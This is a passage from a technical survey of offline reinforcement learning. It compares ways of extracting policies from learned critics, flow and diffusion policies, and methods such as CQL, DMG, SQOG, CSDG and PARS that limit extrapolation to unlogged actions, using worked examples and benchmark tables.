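The theorem doesn't apply if the average logged action is optimal, because the squared penalty pulls towards that average, so it no longer pulls the policy away from the best action. The theorem also requires the critic's slope to be zero at the best action, which fails when that action lies at a joint's limit. In the throttle example, if full throttle were best, the policy would reach it exactly for any c below about 8.3.

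As a remedy, the paper replaces some logged actions in the cloning term with actions from a slowly updated copy of the policy. It does this when the direction towards the copy's action agrees better with the critic's gradient than the direction towards the logged action does. The replacement gets less weight when its value is far from V relative to the usual spread of values in that state. This protects against overestimates, but it also gives less weight to actions that really are much better than average. On the Hopper medium-expert data, the change raised TD3+BC's score from 98.0 to 111.6 and IQL's from 91.5 to 108.5. The IQL baselines match the scores in IQL's original paper, so differences in code may account for some of the gain.

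### Sampling candidates from a clone

The remaining method uses the critic only to choose actions, not to train the policy. It trains the policy by ordinary behavior cloning on the log, samples N actions from it in the current state, and takes the one with the highest Q. The critic still has to score unlogged actions, but only actions that are likely under the cloned policy.

N controls how far the policy departs from the logged policy. An action that the clone takes with probability p becomes at most N times as likely, much as an expectile limits the increase to a factor of τ/(1 − τ). In the four-action example, nine candidates include C 37% of the time, and the policy earns 6.2 on average. With 32 candidates, it takes C 81% of the time and earns 8.8.

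These figures assume that the clone never proposes D, but a neural clone may well do so occasionally. If it proposes D once in a thousand draws, D appears among 32 candidates only 3% of the time, but among 1,024 candidates 64% of the time. Whenever D appears, the policy selects it, because the critic's value for it, 14, is the highest.

| Method | Actions at which it evaluates the critic | Setting that controls departure |
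|---|---|---|
| Weighted cloning (AWR) | logged only | β; 0 gives a clone |
| Policy gradient with cloning | the policy's own, mostly unlogged | c; a very large value gives a clone |
| Candidate sampling | N draws from a clone, mostly near the log | N; 1 gives a clone |

### How much extraction matters

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared these three methods on the same critics. They trained some critics with IQL and others to estimate the logged policy's values, using SARSA on ordinary tasks and a contrastive method on tasks where the agent must reach a given goal. Policy training never affected the critic, so they could extract several policies from one set of values.

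They also varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately, and arranged the scores in a grid that they call a data-scaling matrix. If scores rise mainly with the policy's data, policy extraction is limiting the method, and if they rise mainly with the critic's data, the learned values are limiting it. The study took 15,488 training runs over eight environments.

The policy gradient did at least about as well as AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and critic. These scores are averages over whole grids, including the cells with little data:

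| Task | Critic | AWR | Policy gradient | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| ExORL cheetah | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| ExORL cheetah | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| AntMaze, large | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| AntMaze, large | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AntMaze, large, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| AntMaze, large, any goal | contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |

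The ExORL datasets each contain ten million steps from agents that explored without a task, so the logged actions are varied and mostly poor. On the cheetah, switching the extraction method from AWR to the policy gradient adds 30 points with IQL values and 53 with SARSA values. Switching the critic from SARSA to IQL lowers the score with every extraction method, possibly because these IQL critics used τ = 0.9, which turns noise in the values into overestimates.

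In the ordinary large AntMaze, the order of importance reverses, and the critic matters more than the extraction method. SARSA values fade quickly with distance from the goal, as in the U-shaped maze, so the critic loses the differences that extraction relies on, and every extraction method scores 0. For the version where the policy must reach any goal, Park and colleagues collected new data with a noisy expert that navigates the maze. The logged policy's values were then good enough, and the policy gradient scored 58 with either critic.

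So the value loss matters most when one step of improvement on the logged policy is not enough, as on the five-junction route. When the logged policy's values already rank the actions correctly, a higher τ adds little, and the score depends on how well policy extraction uses that ranking.

#### Why weighted cloning lags

In the any-goal maze, AWR improved mainly with more policy data at every β, and extra critic data helped little. The policy gradient behaved the same way when its cloning term was strong, but improved mainly with more critic data when it was weak. With a cloning term of intermediate strength, it did well across the whole grid of data sizes, even with only 100,000 transitions.

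Park and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that AWR can only average logged actions, while a policy gradient can also move toward unlogged actions that the critic rates highly. On the ExORL walker, AWR's actions stayed near the middle of the range, while the policy gradient's spread much further out. Such extrapolation is risky, but it helped here, perhaps because the exploratory data covered so many actions.

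AWR also effectively ignores most of its data when β is high. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². In the four-action example at β = 1, 1,000 visits give the policy about as much information as 52 equally weighted ones, which is roughly the number of times C occurs. On the smallest any-goal dataset, AWR with β = 3 overfitted badly, with low training loss and high held-out loss.

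AWR still never pushes the policy away from a bad action, because every weight is positive. If each state appears only once, as in most robot data, a flexible network can minimise the loss by giving every logged action a high probability, whatever its weight, which amounts to plain behaviour cloning.

They advise always using the policy gradient and never weighted cloning, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Candidate sampling did best in the ordinary large AntMaze, even though its candidates came from a simple Gaussian clone. They also chose the extraction setting separately for every cell by testing policies in the environment, which is impossible with only logged data. The study covers only continuous actions.

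### States that the log does not contain

Extraction can also fail in states that the policy reaches only after deployment. Park and colleagues measured the distance between a policy's actions and those of a near-optimal expert in three sets of states: the training data, held-out logged data, and the states the policy visits. They trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks and then continued training them in the environment.

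In many of the tasks, the extra experience improved the policy only in the states the policy itself visited. Its error on logged states, both training and held-out, stayed flat while the score rose. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of the score. Offline training had therefore already taught the policy about as much as it could in familiar states, and the remaining performance loss came from unfamiliar ones. The error measure is imperfect because a different but equally good action counts as wrong.

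The way the input describes a state can affect how well a policy handles new states. In the any-goal maze, Park and colleagues replaced the robot's two position coordinates with 64 smooth functions of them, which carry the same information. A clone trained on these functions had nearly the same error on logged states as one trained on the coordinates, but it had a smaller error on the states it visited and scored much higher.

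They suggest collecting data that covers more states, even at the cost of worse actions. In their tests, data from experts with more noise generally led to better policies. For a fixed log, they propose correcting each action during deployment:

a ← a + η ∇Q(s,a)

Here ∇Q is the critic's gradient with respect to the action and η is a step size. The change takes one line of code and beat ordinary IQL on many of eight tasks. It relies on the critic at an unlogged action, possibly in an unfamiliar state, so it needs careful tuning. The step sizes used ranged from 0.0003 on the kitchen task to 1 on the ExORL tasks.

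### Why one Gaussian fits the implicit policy badly

IQL's usual policy is a single Gaussian, which has one peak, while the implicit policy is a reweighted version of the logged policy and can have several. In the obstacle example, suppose half the drivers steer to −0.5 and half to 0.5. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 38% of its actions lie within 0.25 of straight ahead. Its most likely action is exactly straight ahead, which the critic never had to evaluate.

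Hansen-Estruch and colleagues used AWR to train a Gaussian policy on a problem with three clusters of actions, and it failed to match the implicit policy at every β they tried. They add that an ordinary actor-critic method can partly adjust to the Gaussian's limits, because its critic evaluates the actual policy. An IQL critic trains without the policy, so its values never reflect those limits.

IDQL keeps an IQL-style critic and trains a diffusion model to imitate the logged actions. The diffusion model generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps, and it can represent action distributions with separate peaks. At each decision, IDQL samples between 32 and 128 candidate actions from this model and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

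| D4RL total | IQL | IDQL |
|---|---|---|
| Six AntMaze datasets, published IQL scores | 378.0 | 474.6 |
| Six AntMaze datasets, one τ per group of tasks | 368.4 | 439.3 |
| Nine locomotion datasets, published IQL scores | 692.4 | 739.2 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because the same team ran both methods with similar tuning. It shows a gain of 71 points. On the published scores, the two large mazes account for 44 of the 97 points.

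The quality of the clone mattered as much as its flexibility. A plain network often generated outliers that the critic could value highly, and drawing more candidates from it lowered the scores. A larger network with layer normalisation produced fewer outliers, and drawing more candidates from it did no harm. Training the diffusion model with AWR weights didn't help, which is consistent with the observation that a very flexible model fits every training point regardless of its weight.

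### Flow policies

Since 2025, much of this work has used flow policies, which also turn noise into actions but are simpler to train. The network learns velocities that move noise toward actions. For a logged action of 0.6 and a noise value of −0.4, training picks a point on the straight line between them, such as −0.15, and teaches the network to output a velocity of 1.0 there. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocities for about ten small steps.

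Improving the policy means passing the critic's gradient back through all of these steps, which is slow and often unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by training two policies. The first is a flow trained only to imitate the logged actions. The second maps the same noise to an action in a single step. Its loss falls as Q rises and grows with the squared distance from the flow's output. The agent deploys the one-step policy.

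They tested this on 50 OGBench tasks from ten environments, comparing it with versions of the same code that used other extraction methods. The table shows success rates averaged over the environments.

| Extraction method for the flow policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Weighted cloning | 16.0% |
| Gradient through every flow step | 28.6% |
| One-step policy (flow Q-learning) | 43.8% |

In all three versions, the policy supplies the actions for the critic's targets. Changing the extraction method therefore changes the critic too, so the gaps between versions do not come from extraction alone. The critic is also no longer in-sample, so the penalty has to keep its targets near the data.

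IDQL's advantage did not carry over to these tasks, where it averaged 23.0%, against 23.4% for IQL with a Gaussian policy. IDQL did better at moving a single cube (95% against 83%) but much worse in the large ant maze (21% against 53%).

Newer methods differ mainly in where they apply the critic's gradient. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) computes it at the finished action, carries it back through the cloned flow rather than the flow being trained, and fits the trained flow's velocities to the result. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the flow only by cloning and adds the critic's gradient at each step while generating an action. This beat choosing the best of 4 candidate actions, but choosing the best of 16 did as well or slightly better, with far more computation.

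*Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (Sochopoulos, Whitammer et al., 2026) adapts weighted cloning by using the advantage weights to decide which logged action each noise value should lead to. It matches noise to nearby actions, which straightens the paths enough to generate an action in two steps. On eight OGBench environments, the method averages 59% success, against 55% for adjoint matching, 44% for flow Q-learning and 11% for ordinary weighted cloning with a flow. It also samples several candidate actions and takes the best, both in the critic's targets and when acting, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the new use of the weights.

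### Keeping candidate selection near the data

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue against using the critic to train the policy at all, because a better policy cannot collect corrective data offline. They freeze a flow policy cloned from the logged data and use the critic only to choose among its candidate actions. This raised the average success rate of a method with an IQL critic from 47.9% to 68.5% on 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench.

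The result contradicts the advice of the 2024 study, but it benefited from the choice of N, which Lin and colleagues picked separately for each task using the same average scores they report. In the large ant maze, the best N for the IQL critic was 1 on three of the five tasks. The critic has no effect when there is only one candidate, so on those tasks plain cloning beat using the critic to select actions.

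A plain Q-learning critic with no protection against unlogged actions averaged 61.5%, better than the original IQL method but below the 68.5% that the IQL critic reached with the same clone. This suggests that restricting the candidates makes up for some of the critic's errors, but that the value loss still matters.

On a task with two cubes, the success rate with the IQL critic rose from 5% with one candidate to 69% with two and 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to unlogged actions with inflated values, like D in the four-action example.

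Their evidence that critic-trained policies drift from the data is harder to interpret. On one task, they marked the region containing 95% of a clone's actions and measured the share of each policy's actions that fell outside it. This share was 6.8% for a clone, 16.8% for a policy gradient with cloning, and 31.3% for weighted cloning. But a policy can also leave that region by choosing rare logged actions more often, so the measure doesn't separate extrapolation from other departures from the logged policy.

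Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, try to make a large N safe by changing the score. They clone the log with a mixture of several Gaussians, which gives the probability of any action directly, and rank each candidate by

average Q − λ × (disagreement between critics) + w × z

where z measures how probable the action is under the clone, compared with the other candidates in the same state. To compute z, they take the logarithm of each candidate's probability, subtract the average over the candidates and divide by the standard deviation. Raw log-probabilities vary widely from state to state, and this puts them on a common scale, so one value of w can serve everywhere.

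Suppose candidates A, B, C and D have probabilities of 55%, 40%, 5% and 0.1%, and the critics agree. The candidates' z values are 0.90, 0.77, −0.06 and −1.61. With w = 0 the rule picks D. With w between about 2.6 and 7.3 it picks C, and above that it picks B. A larger w protects against the critic's error, but too large a value makes the rule pass over C, the best logged action.

GEM uses 1,024 candidates by default. It scores 54.4, 49.6 and 101.0 on the three HalfCheetah datasets, a few points above IQL on each. ReBRAC, a tuned Gaussian policy with cloning penalties, scores higher than GEM on all three.

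No method has proved best overall. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) treats candidate sampling and the policy gradient with behavioral cloning as the two standard techniques, and chooses between them by environment.

### Language models

In text generation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains Q and V on logged text much as IQL does, using extra output layers on a language model. A second model imitates the logged text. To generate a token, ILQL adds a value term to that model's score:

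log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + β(Q(s,a) − V(s)) + constant

AWR aims for this policy, but ILQL computes it directly, which is possible because the list of tokens is finite. Changing β doesn't require retraining the policy. V is the same for every token, so only Q shifts the probabilities.

Unlike AWR, ILQL evaluates the critic at every token in the vocabulary, and a language model gives each one a nonzero probability. If the four actions were tokens and the imitating model gave D a probability of 0.1%, raising β from 0.5 to 1 would increase the policy's probability of choosing D from 9% to 52% and lower the average true value from 7.3 to 5.8. ILQL therefore adds a penalty like the one in CQL, which lowers the values of tokens that the log does not contain. The original experiments used small models on tasks such as Wordle, so they don't show how well the method works at the scale of current language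 models.

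## Letting the critic generalise a little beyond the logged actions

In-sample learning cannot use an action missing from the log to raise its estimate of a state's value. Suppose the log contains throttle settings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in some state, and 0.65 would be slightly better than any of them. IQL's V can rise only to the value of the best logged setting, 0.6, and bootstrapping carries that limit back to earlier states. If a better setting earned 0.01 more reward at each step, the missed reward would add up to about 1 over a long task with γ = 0.99. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that in-sample methods give up the main advantage of neural networks, their ability to generalise beyond the training examples.

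The objection is slightly too strong. An IQL critic already generalises across similar states, and a policy that follows the critic's gradient can choose unlogged actions after training. In-sample learning only keeps the values of unlogged actions out of the training targets. The methods below include some of those values in the targets.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets the critic evaluate any action but trains it to give unlogged actions low values. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

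loss = α [ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) − average Q(s,a) over logged actions ] + ½ (Q(s,a) − target)²

The sum covers every action, logged or not, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest action value in the state, so minimising it lowers the value of whichever action the critic rates highest. Subtracting the average raises the values of the logged actions. In the four-action example, the penalty at first lowers D's value in proportion to 0.98 and raises the values of A, B and C in proportion to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.03.

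CQL comes with a lower-bound guarantee. If the critic is a table and the data are plentiful, each round of training for a policy π gives

Q(s,a) = target − α ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

An action loses value if π takes it more often than the log does, and gains value if π takes it less often. The average penalty over π's choices is α times the sum over actions of (π − μ)²/μ. This is never negative, so the learned value of a state under π never exceeds the true value. With limited data, this holds only if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The guarantee applies to the state's average value, so individual actions can still be overestimated.

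The learned value can also be far too low. Let π take each action in proportion to exp(Q), and suppose D's value has fallen so far that π almost never takes it. With α = 1, the values settle at 0.93 for A, 3.58 for B and 3.20 for C. C loses almost seven points because π takes it 39% of the time, while it makes up only 5% of the logged actions. CQL therefore penalises rare logged actions as well as unlogged ones. The learned value of the state is 3.3, while π's true value is 6.2. The guarantee holds, but a greedy policy now picks B over C. With α = 0.5, C stays ahead of B, at 4.5 to 4.0.

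### How an update carries to a nearby action

Mao and colleagues start from a single gradient step. The critic trains on a logged pair (s, a), and the question is what happens to its value for a nearby action ã that the log lacks. Their theorem gives, up to a small remainder,

new Q(s,ã) = Q(s,ã) + C₁ [ target(s,ã) − Q(s,ã) + C₂ × distance ]

Here target(s,ã) is the target that a logged transition with ã would have supplied, and the distance is between ã and a. C₁ lies between 0 and 1. Without the last term, this is exactly the update that real data on ã would have produced. The proof has three steps:

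1. The change at ã equals the learning rate times the kernel between the two actions times the gap between target and value at a. C₁ is the learning rate times that kernel.
2. If the critic and the true target both change gradually with the action, the gap at ã differs from the gap at a by at most a constant times the distance. This gives the term with C₂.
3. If ã is close enough to a, the two gradients point in similar directions and C₁ is not negative. A small learning rate keeps it below 1.

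Suppose the critic's value for a throttle of 0.6 is 3, the target for that throttle is 3.2, and the constant in step 2 is 10. The gap at 0.6 is 0.2, so the gap at 0.61 is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the update moves the value at 0.61 in the right direction. At 0.63 the gap is between −0.1 and 0.5, so the same update could move the value there in the wrong direction. Once training has closed the gap at 0.6, the gap at 0.61 can still be as large as 0.1.

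### A target that mixes two maxima

Doubly mild generalization (DMG) limits the use of unlogged actions in two ways. The target considers only actions within a distance ε of an action logged in the same state, and it gives them only part of the weight:

target = r + γ [ λ × (highest Q among nearby actions) + (1 − λ) × (highest Q among logged actions) ]

The nearby actions include the logged ones. In the throttle example, the critic's value rises by 5 per unit, from 1 at a setting of 0.2 to 3 at 0.6. With ε = 0.1, the best nearby setting is 0.7, where the critic's value is 3.5.

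| Next-state value in the target | Value | Target (r = 0, γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Best logged action (λ = 0) | 3 | 2.70 |
| Mixture with λ = 0.25 | 3.125 | 2.81 |
| Best nearby action (λ = 1) | 3.5 | 3.15 |
| Best of all actions (full throttle) | 5 | 4.50 |

Mao and colleagues analyse a best case and a worst case. In the best case, the critic's values for nearby actions are as accurate as if it had trained on their real outcomes. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best policy within the data, because it chooses from a larger set of correctly valued actions.

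In the worst case, the values of nearby actions can be wrong, and the only assumption is that the critic is smooth: a change of d in the action changes its value by at most Kd. The best nearby action then exceeds the best logged one by at most εK, so one update raises the target by at most γλεK. This excess compounds through bootstrapping as the bias from a maximum does, so the total overestimate is at most

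λεKγ / (1 − γ)

With K = 5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, the error bound is 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and 12.4 at γ = 0.99. With λ = 1, it is 4.5 and 49.5. The best logged action is worth 3, so the bound of 12.4 is about four times that value. The error gets that large only if, in state after state, the critic rises at its steepest rate just outside the data and the true values do not.

A further theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall behind the best in-sample policy, but only when ε is very small. In this state, the best logged setting beats the next one by 1.5. With λ = 0.25, the proof requires ε < 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and ε < 0.012 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee therefore covers only a policy that stays very close to the best logged action.

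In Mao and colleagues' bound, λ shrinks the generalisation error that enters at each update. But once an error is in the value of a logged action, the in-sample part of the target passes it on as well, so it travels back at the full discount γ. Mao and colleagues say instead that λ reduces this discount to λγ. Yang and colleagues describe the effect correctly for their later method.

λ does weaken the self-excitation loop, in which raising a logged pair's value raises its own target. For one logged pair x, the gap now grows only if

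γ [ λ k(x, x*) + (1 − λ) k(x, x₀) ] > k(x, x)

where x* is the next state with its highest-scoring nearby action and x₀ the same state with its best logged action. Suppose k(x, x*) is 1.5 times k(x, x), k(x, x₀) is 0.8 times, and γ = 0.99. The left side is 1.49 times the right at λ = 1 and 0.97 times at λ = 0.25, so the mixture stops the divergence.

### The algorithm and its results

Searching for the best action within ε of the data would be slow, so the practical algorithm uses a learned policy to supply a nearby action. The policy is trained to maximise Q minus a cloning penalty of strength ν that gives more weight to logged actions with a high advantage. An expectile V, with IQL's usual τ, approximates the highest value among the logged actions. The algorithm doesn't use ε, so it doesn't enforce the distance that the theorems assume.

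λ is 0.25 on every task. DMG raised the total over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets from IQL's 692.4 to 806.8, and over six AntMaze datasets from 392.4 to 439.4. Adding it to two other in-sample methods raised the locomotion total of XQL from 725.3 to 792.7 and that of SQL from 747.5 to 804.2. On the medium-expert datasets SQL did slightly worse with DMG than without it, which fits the idea that generalisation matters most when the logged actions are mediocre.

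One set of ablations varied λ and another varied ν. Learned values rose with λ, and at high λ they diverged in some runs. Values also rose as the cloning term weakened, because the policy then moved further from the data. Intermediate settings scored best in both cases. The best ν was 0.1 for the medium, medium-replay and random data and 10 for the expert and medium-expert data.

The comparison with IQL doesn't isolate the effect of unlogged actions. DMG trains its policy with the critic's gradient instead of by weighted cloning alone, which can raise scores even if the critic stays the same. The mixture also raises the target when the policy chooses a logged action. In the four-action example at τ = 0.7, V is 3.06. If the policy picks C, the mixture with λ = 0.25 is 4.80, the same as the expectile at τ = 0.92. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater optimism about logged actions.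 That optimism is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since Zhao and Chen found that a higher τ tended to lower IQL's scores on the medium locomotion data.

### Smoothing the critic around logged actions

Yao and colleagues leave the usual target alone and train the critic directly at unlogged actions. Their method, SQOG, starts from TD3+BC and adds one term to the critic's loss:

β ( Q(s, a + noise) − Q(s, a) )²

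The gradient flows only through the noisy action's value, so the term pulls the value of a nearby action towards that of the logged one, but not the reverse. In the throttle example, it pulls the value of 0.7 down from 3.5 towards 3, and the value of 0.45, halfway between the logged 0.3 and 0.6, towards both 1.5 and 3. This flattens the slope just outside the data, where straight-line extrapolation does the most harm, but it also flattens slopes that were correct.

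The theory concerns the convex hull of the logged pairs and a margin around it, but the algorithm perturbs logged actions by up to 0.5 per joint, on a range from −1 to 1, without computing a hull. The critic therefore gets no direct training on actions that are deep inside the hull but far from any logged action.

The SQOG paper mainly criticises earlier methods for undervaluing good unlogged actions. It tests this by training critics on a million samples from a simulated double pendulum with a one-dimensional action, then comparing learned and true values across the whole action range in the two most common states. In one state the best action lay in a gap between logged actions, and in the other it lay outside their range. TD3+BC's critic was inaccurate in both regions, while SQOG's followed the true values closely in most places. This is a small sample, since it covers only two states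 of one simple system.

SQOG averaged 70.7 over 12 locomotion datasets, against 68.4 for MCQ and 58.2 for TD3+BC. MCQ is a 2022 method that softens CQL's penalty with a generative model of the logged actions. SQOG trained in 0.4 hours, compared with 8.0 for MCQ and 10.8 for CQL. A β of 0.5 generally worked best, and larger values made the critic less accurate on logged actions.

### An in-sample target plus a local correction

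The August 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, CSDG, writes the target as

r + γ [ V(s′) + λ ( S(s′) − V(s′) ) ]

V is the expectile, and S averages the critic's values at two noisy copies of the policy's action, one with a little noise and one with more. The formula is DMG's mixture rearranged, with λ again at 0.25. The averaging is new, and it makes the target less sensitive to a narrow spike in the critic. TD3 already adds a little noise to its target actions for the same reason.

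Writing the target this way gives a bound that needs no smoothness constant, because it uses the gap between S and V directly. If e is the largest such gap in any state once training has converged, the result differs from the purely in-sample one by at most γλe/(1 − γ). With e = 0.5, λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, that is about 12.4, the same as in the DMG example. But e also includes the amount by which the expectile falls short of the value of the best logged action, so a large e doesn't necessarily mean that the critic is extrapolating.

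Yang and colleagues also show that the correction does no harm if λ times the average advantage of the noisy actions is at least (1 − λ) times the average loss in the in-sample part of the policy. At λ = 0.25, the advantage must be at least three times the loss. Checking this would require the true values of unlogged actions, which the log does not contain.

They also tested distance more directly than DMG's ablations did, by varying the larger of the two noise levels:

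| Noise scale | Limit per joint | Six locomotion datasets (average) | Two large AntMaze datasets (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 89.9 | 45.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 58.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 40.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 84.7 | 40.1 |

Moderate noise was best on seven of the eight datasets. In AntMaze, scores were at least 12 points lower with either a smaller or a larger radius, so the gain depends on choosing it well. The best radius, a limit of 0.5 on each of the robot's eight joints, allows a total displacement of up to 1.4, a quarter of the greatest distance between any two possible actions.

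CSDG scored a total of 875.6 over 12 locomotion datasets, against 860.8 for DMG, 848.2 for SQOG and 821.5 for MCQ. Random data remained difficult, and on the random Hopper dataset CSDG scored 8.2 and MCQ scored 31.0. On the nine usual locomotion datasets, the full method totalled 820.1, but adding the same target correction to IQL gave only 756.9. Both versions use an expectile V with the same τ, so much of the difference probably comes from other parts of the full method, perhaps the policy step.

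### Reward scaling and penalties on impossible actions

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* introduces PARS, a method designed to lower the critic's value estimates outside the data without penalising any action the agent could take. PARS adds two changes to TD3+BC and uses a small ensemble of critics.

PARS multiplies all rewards by a large constant and applies layer normalisation to the critic. Larger targets force the network to separate nearby inputs more finely, and layer normalisation stops it from doing so by stretching its inputs. Updating the value of a logged action then has less effect on the values of distant actions. In the circle test, the kernel between a point on the edge of the data and the region outside was high at a reward scale of 1 and much lower at 100. At the larger scale, predictions outside the circle stayed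 closer to zero, where they began.

This argument assumes that good values are positive. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, as in many AntMaze experiments, all logged actions have negative values, and an unlogged action whose value is left near zero would look better than any of them.

PARS also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions that no robot could perform. For example, if a joint accepts commands from −1 to 1, the penalty might apply to commands of 100 to 200 in either direction. CQL can lower the value of a good action, but this penalty is never applied to feasible actions. The straight line that a ReLU network follows outside the data must turn downward somewhere before the penalised region. That turn may come after the joint's limit, so the penalty makes overestimates at the limit less likely but does not rule them out. Moving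 the penalised region close to the feasible one lowered scores, probably because the penalty then distorted the values of feasible actions.

In the ablations, larger rewards steadily improved scores when the critic had layer normalisation. The penalty also helped by itself, though less at large reward scales, and the combination did best. On the six usual AntMaze datasets, PARS totalled 534.9. On two datasets from a larger maze, it scored 66.4 and 51.4, while none of the ten comparison methods scored above 22.4 on either.

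Adding reward scaling and layer normalisation to IQL raised its score from 45.4 to 60.4 on one large maze and from 13.3 to 36.6 on the largest. Adding the penalty on impossible actions then improved scores very little, as expected, because IQL's critic never uses unlogged actions in its targets. Some of PARS's improvement therefore comes from more accurate values inside the data.

### Judging unlogged actions one at a time

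Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that unlogged actions can be good or bad at any distance from the logged data, so distance is the wrong test. Their method trains a model to predict the next state from a state and an action. To judge an action, it compares the value of the predicted next state with the values of the next states predicted for 25 actions sampled from a clone of the logged policy. If the first value exceeds a chosen quantile of the 25, the method raises the action's value in the target, and otherwise lowers it.

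This moves the extrapolation from the critic to the model, which has no data on the unlogged action either. The V used to score the next states is an expectile fitted directly to r + γV(s′), so lucky transitions also raise it. Chen and colleagues prove that their adjustment changes the critic's values by at most 2λR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and λ is the weight on the adjustment. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000λ, while no true value can exceed 100.

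### Guarantees and smoothness

CQL's lower bound for a table needs no smoothness, while DMG's overestimation bound needs a critic with a fixed K. DMG's one-step theorem also needs the reward, the environment's transitions and the critic's gradient with respect to its weights to change gradually with the action. A ReLU critic always has some K, but it doesn't strictly meet the gradient condition, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The constant in the one-step theorem also grows with the number of states, so for a robot with continuous states the guaranteed neighbourhood could be extremely small.

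K can grow during training, as can the constant in Li and colleagues' distance bound, so DMG's bound is most reliable when training is already stable. SQOG's analysis assumes infinitely wide networks, as in neural tangent kernel theory. CSDG's bound does not assume smoothness, but it depends on a gap that can only be measured afterwards.

The condition on the environment can fail even if the network is smooth. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left misses the object.

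### When the best action is far from the data

Even if full throttle is the best setting, DMG with ε = 0.1 stops at 0.7. Further training doesn't help, because the neighbourhood surrounds the logged actions and does not move with the policy. SQOG pulls values beyond the data towards the nearest logged ones, and PARS is designed to keep them below the best logged value, so either would choose full throttle only by accident. In the four-action example, D has no logged neighbours, so a critic that generalises only locally would miss it even if its true value were 14.

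This caution sacrifices some performance when the network happens to extrapolate well. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a method that trusts the critic everywhere may beat theirs if the critic suits the task closely. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether the critic extrapolates well or the car would skid at full throttle.

An agent that can gather more data can loosen the limits gradually. DMG does this in its fine-tuning experiments, where λ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the cloning term shrinks to 1% of its starting strength. Over a million environment steps, DMG's AntMaze total rose from 439.4 to 556.4, while IQL's rose from 392.4 to 490.4.

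### Gains compared with tuning differences

The totals below come from the tables of the papers in this section. ReBRAC adds tuned cloning penalties to TD3, and SAC-N uses the minimum over many critics.

| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 to 392.4 |
| SQOG | 789.1 | not reported |
| ReBRAC | 796.2 | 461.2 |
| DMG | 806.8 | 439.4 |
| CSDG | 820.1 | 445.8 |
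| SAC-N | 834.0 | 0.0 |
| PARS | 849.4 | 534.9 |

DMG's lead over IQL on locomotion is too large to be explained by tuning τ. DMG gains 114 points, while choosing the best τ for each dataset in hindsight gained IQL only 34 in Zhao and Chen's tests. But ReBRAC and SAC-N gain about as much or more without an in-sample target, so the improvement seems to come from using unlogged actions with some restraint, whatever form the restraint takes.

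The differences among the newer methods are harder to trust. MCQ totals 756.4 on the nine locomotion datasets in Yao and colleagues' table but 796.3 in the table for PARS. This 40-point gap for one method is larger than the range from SQOG to CSDG.

The AntMaze results give weaker support for local generalisation. DMG beats IQL by 47 points there, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues gained 71 by keeping an in-sample critic and changing only the policy. ReBRAC also scores higher than DMG and CSDG. PARS scores well above all of them, and its lead is larger than the differences between reruns of the same method, but it was also tuned over about ten settings and used four critics on these tasks. SAC-N scores zero, which shows that a penalty strong enough for locomotion can fail completely when the reward is far away.
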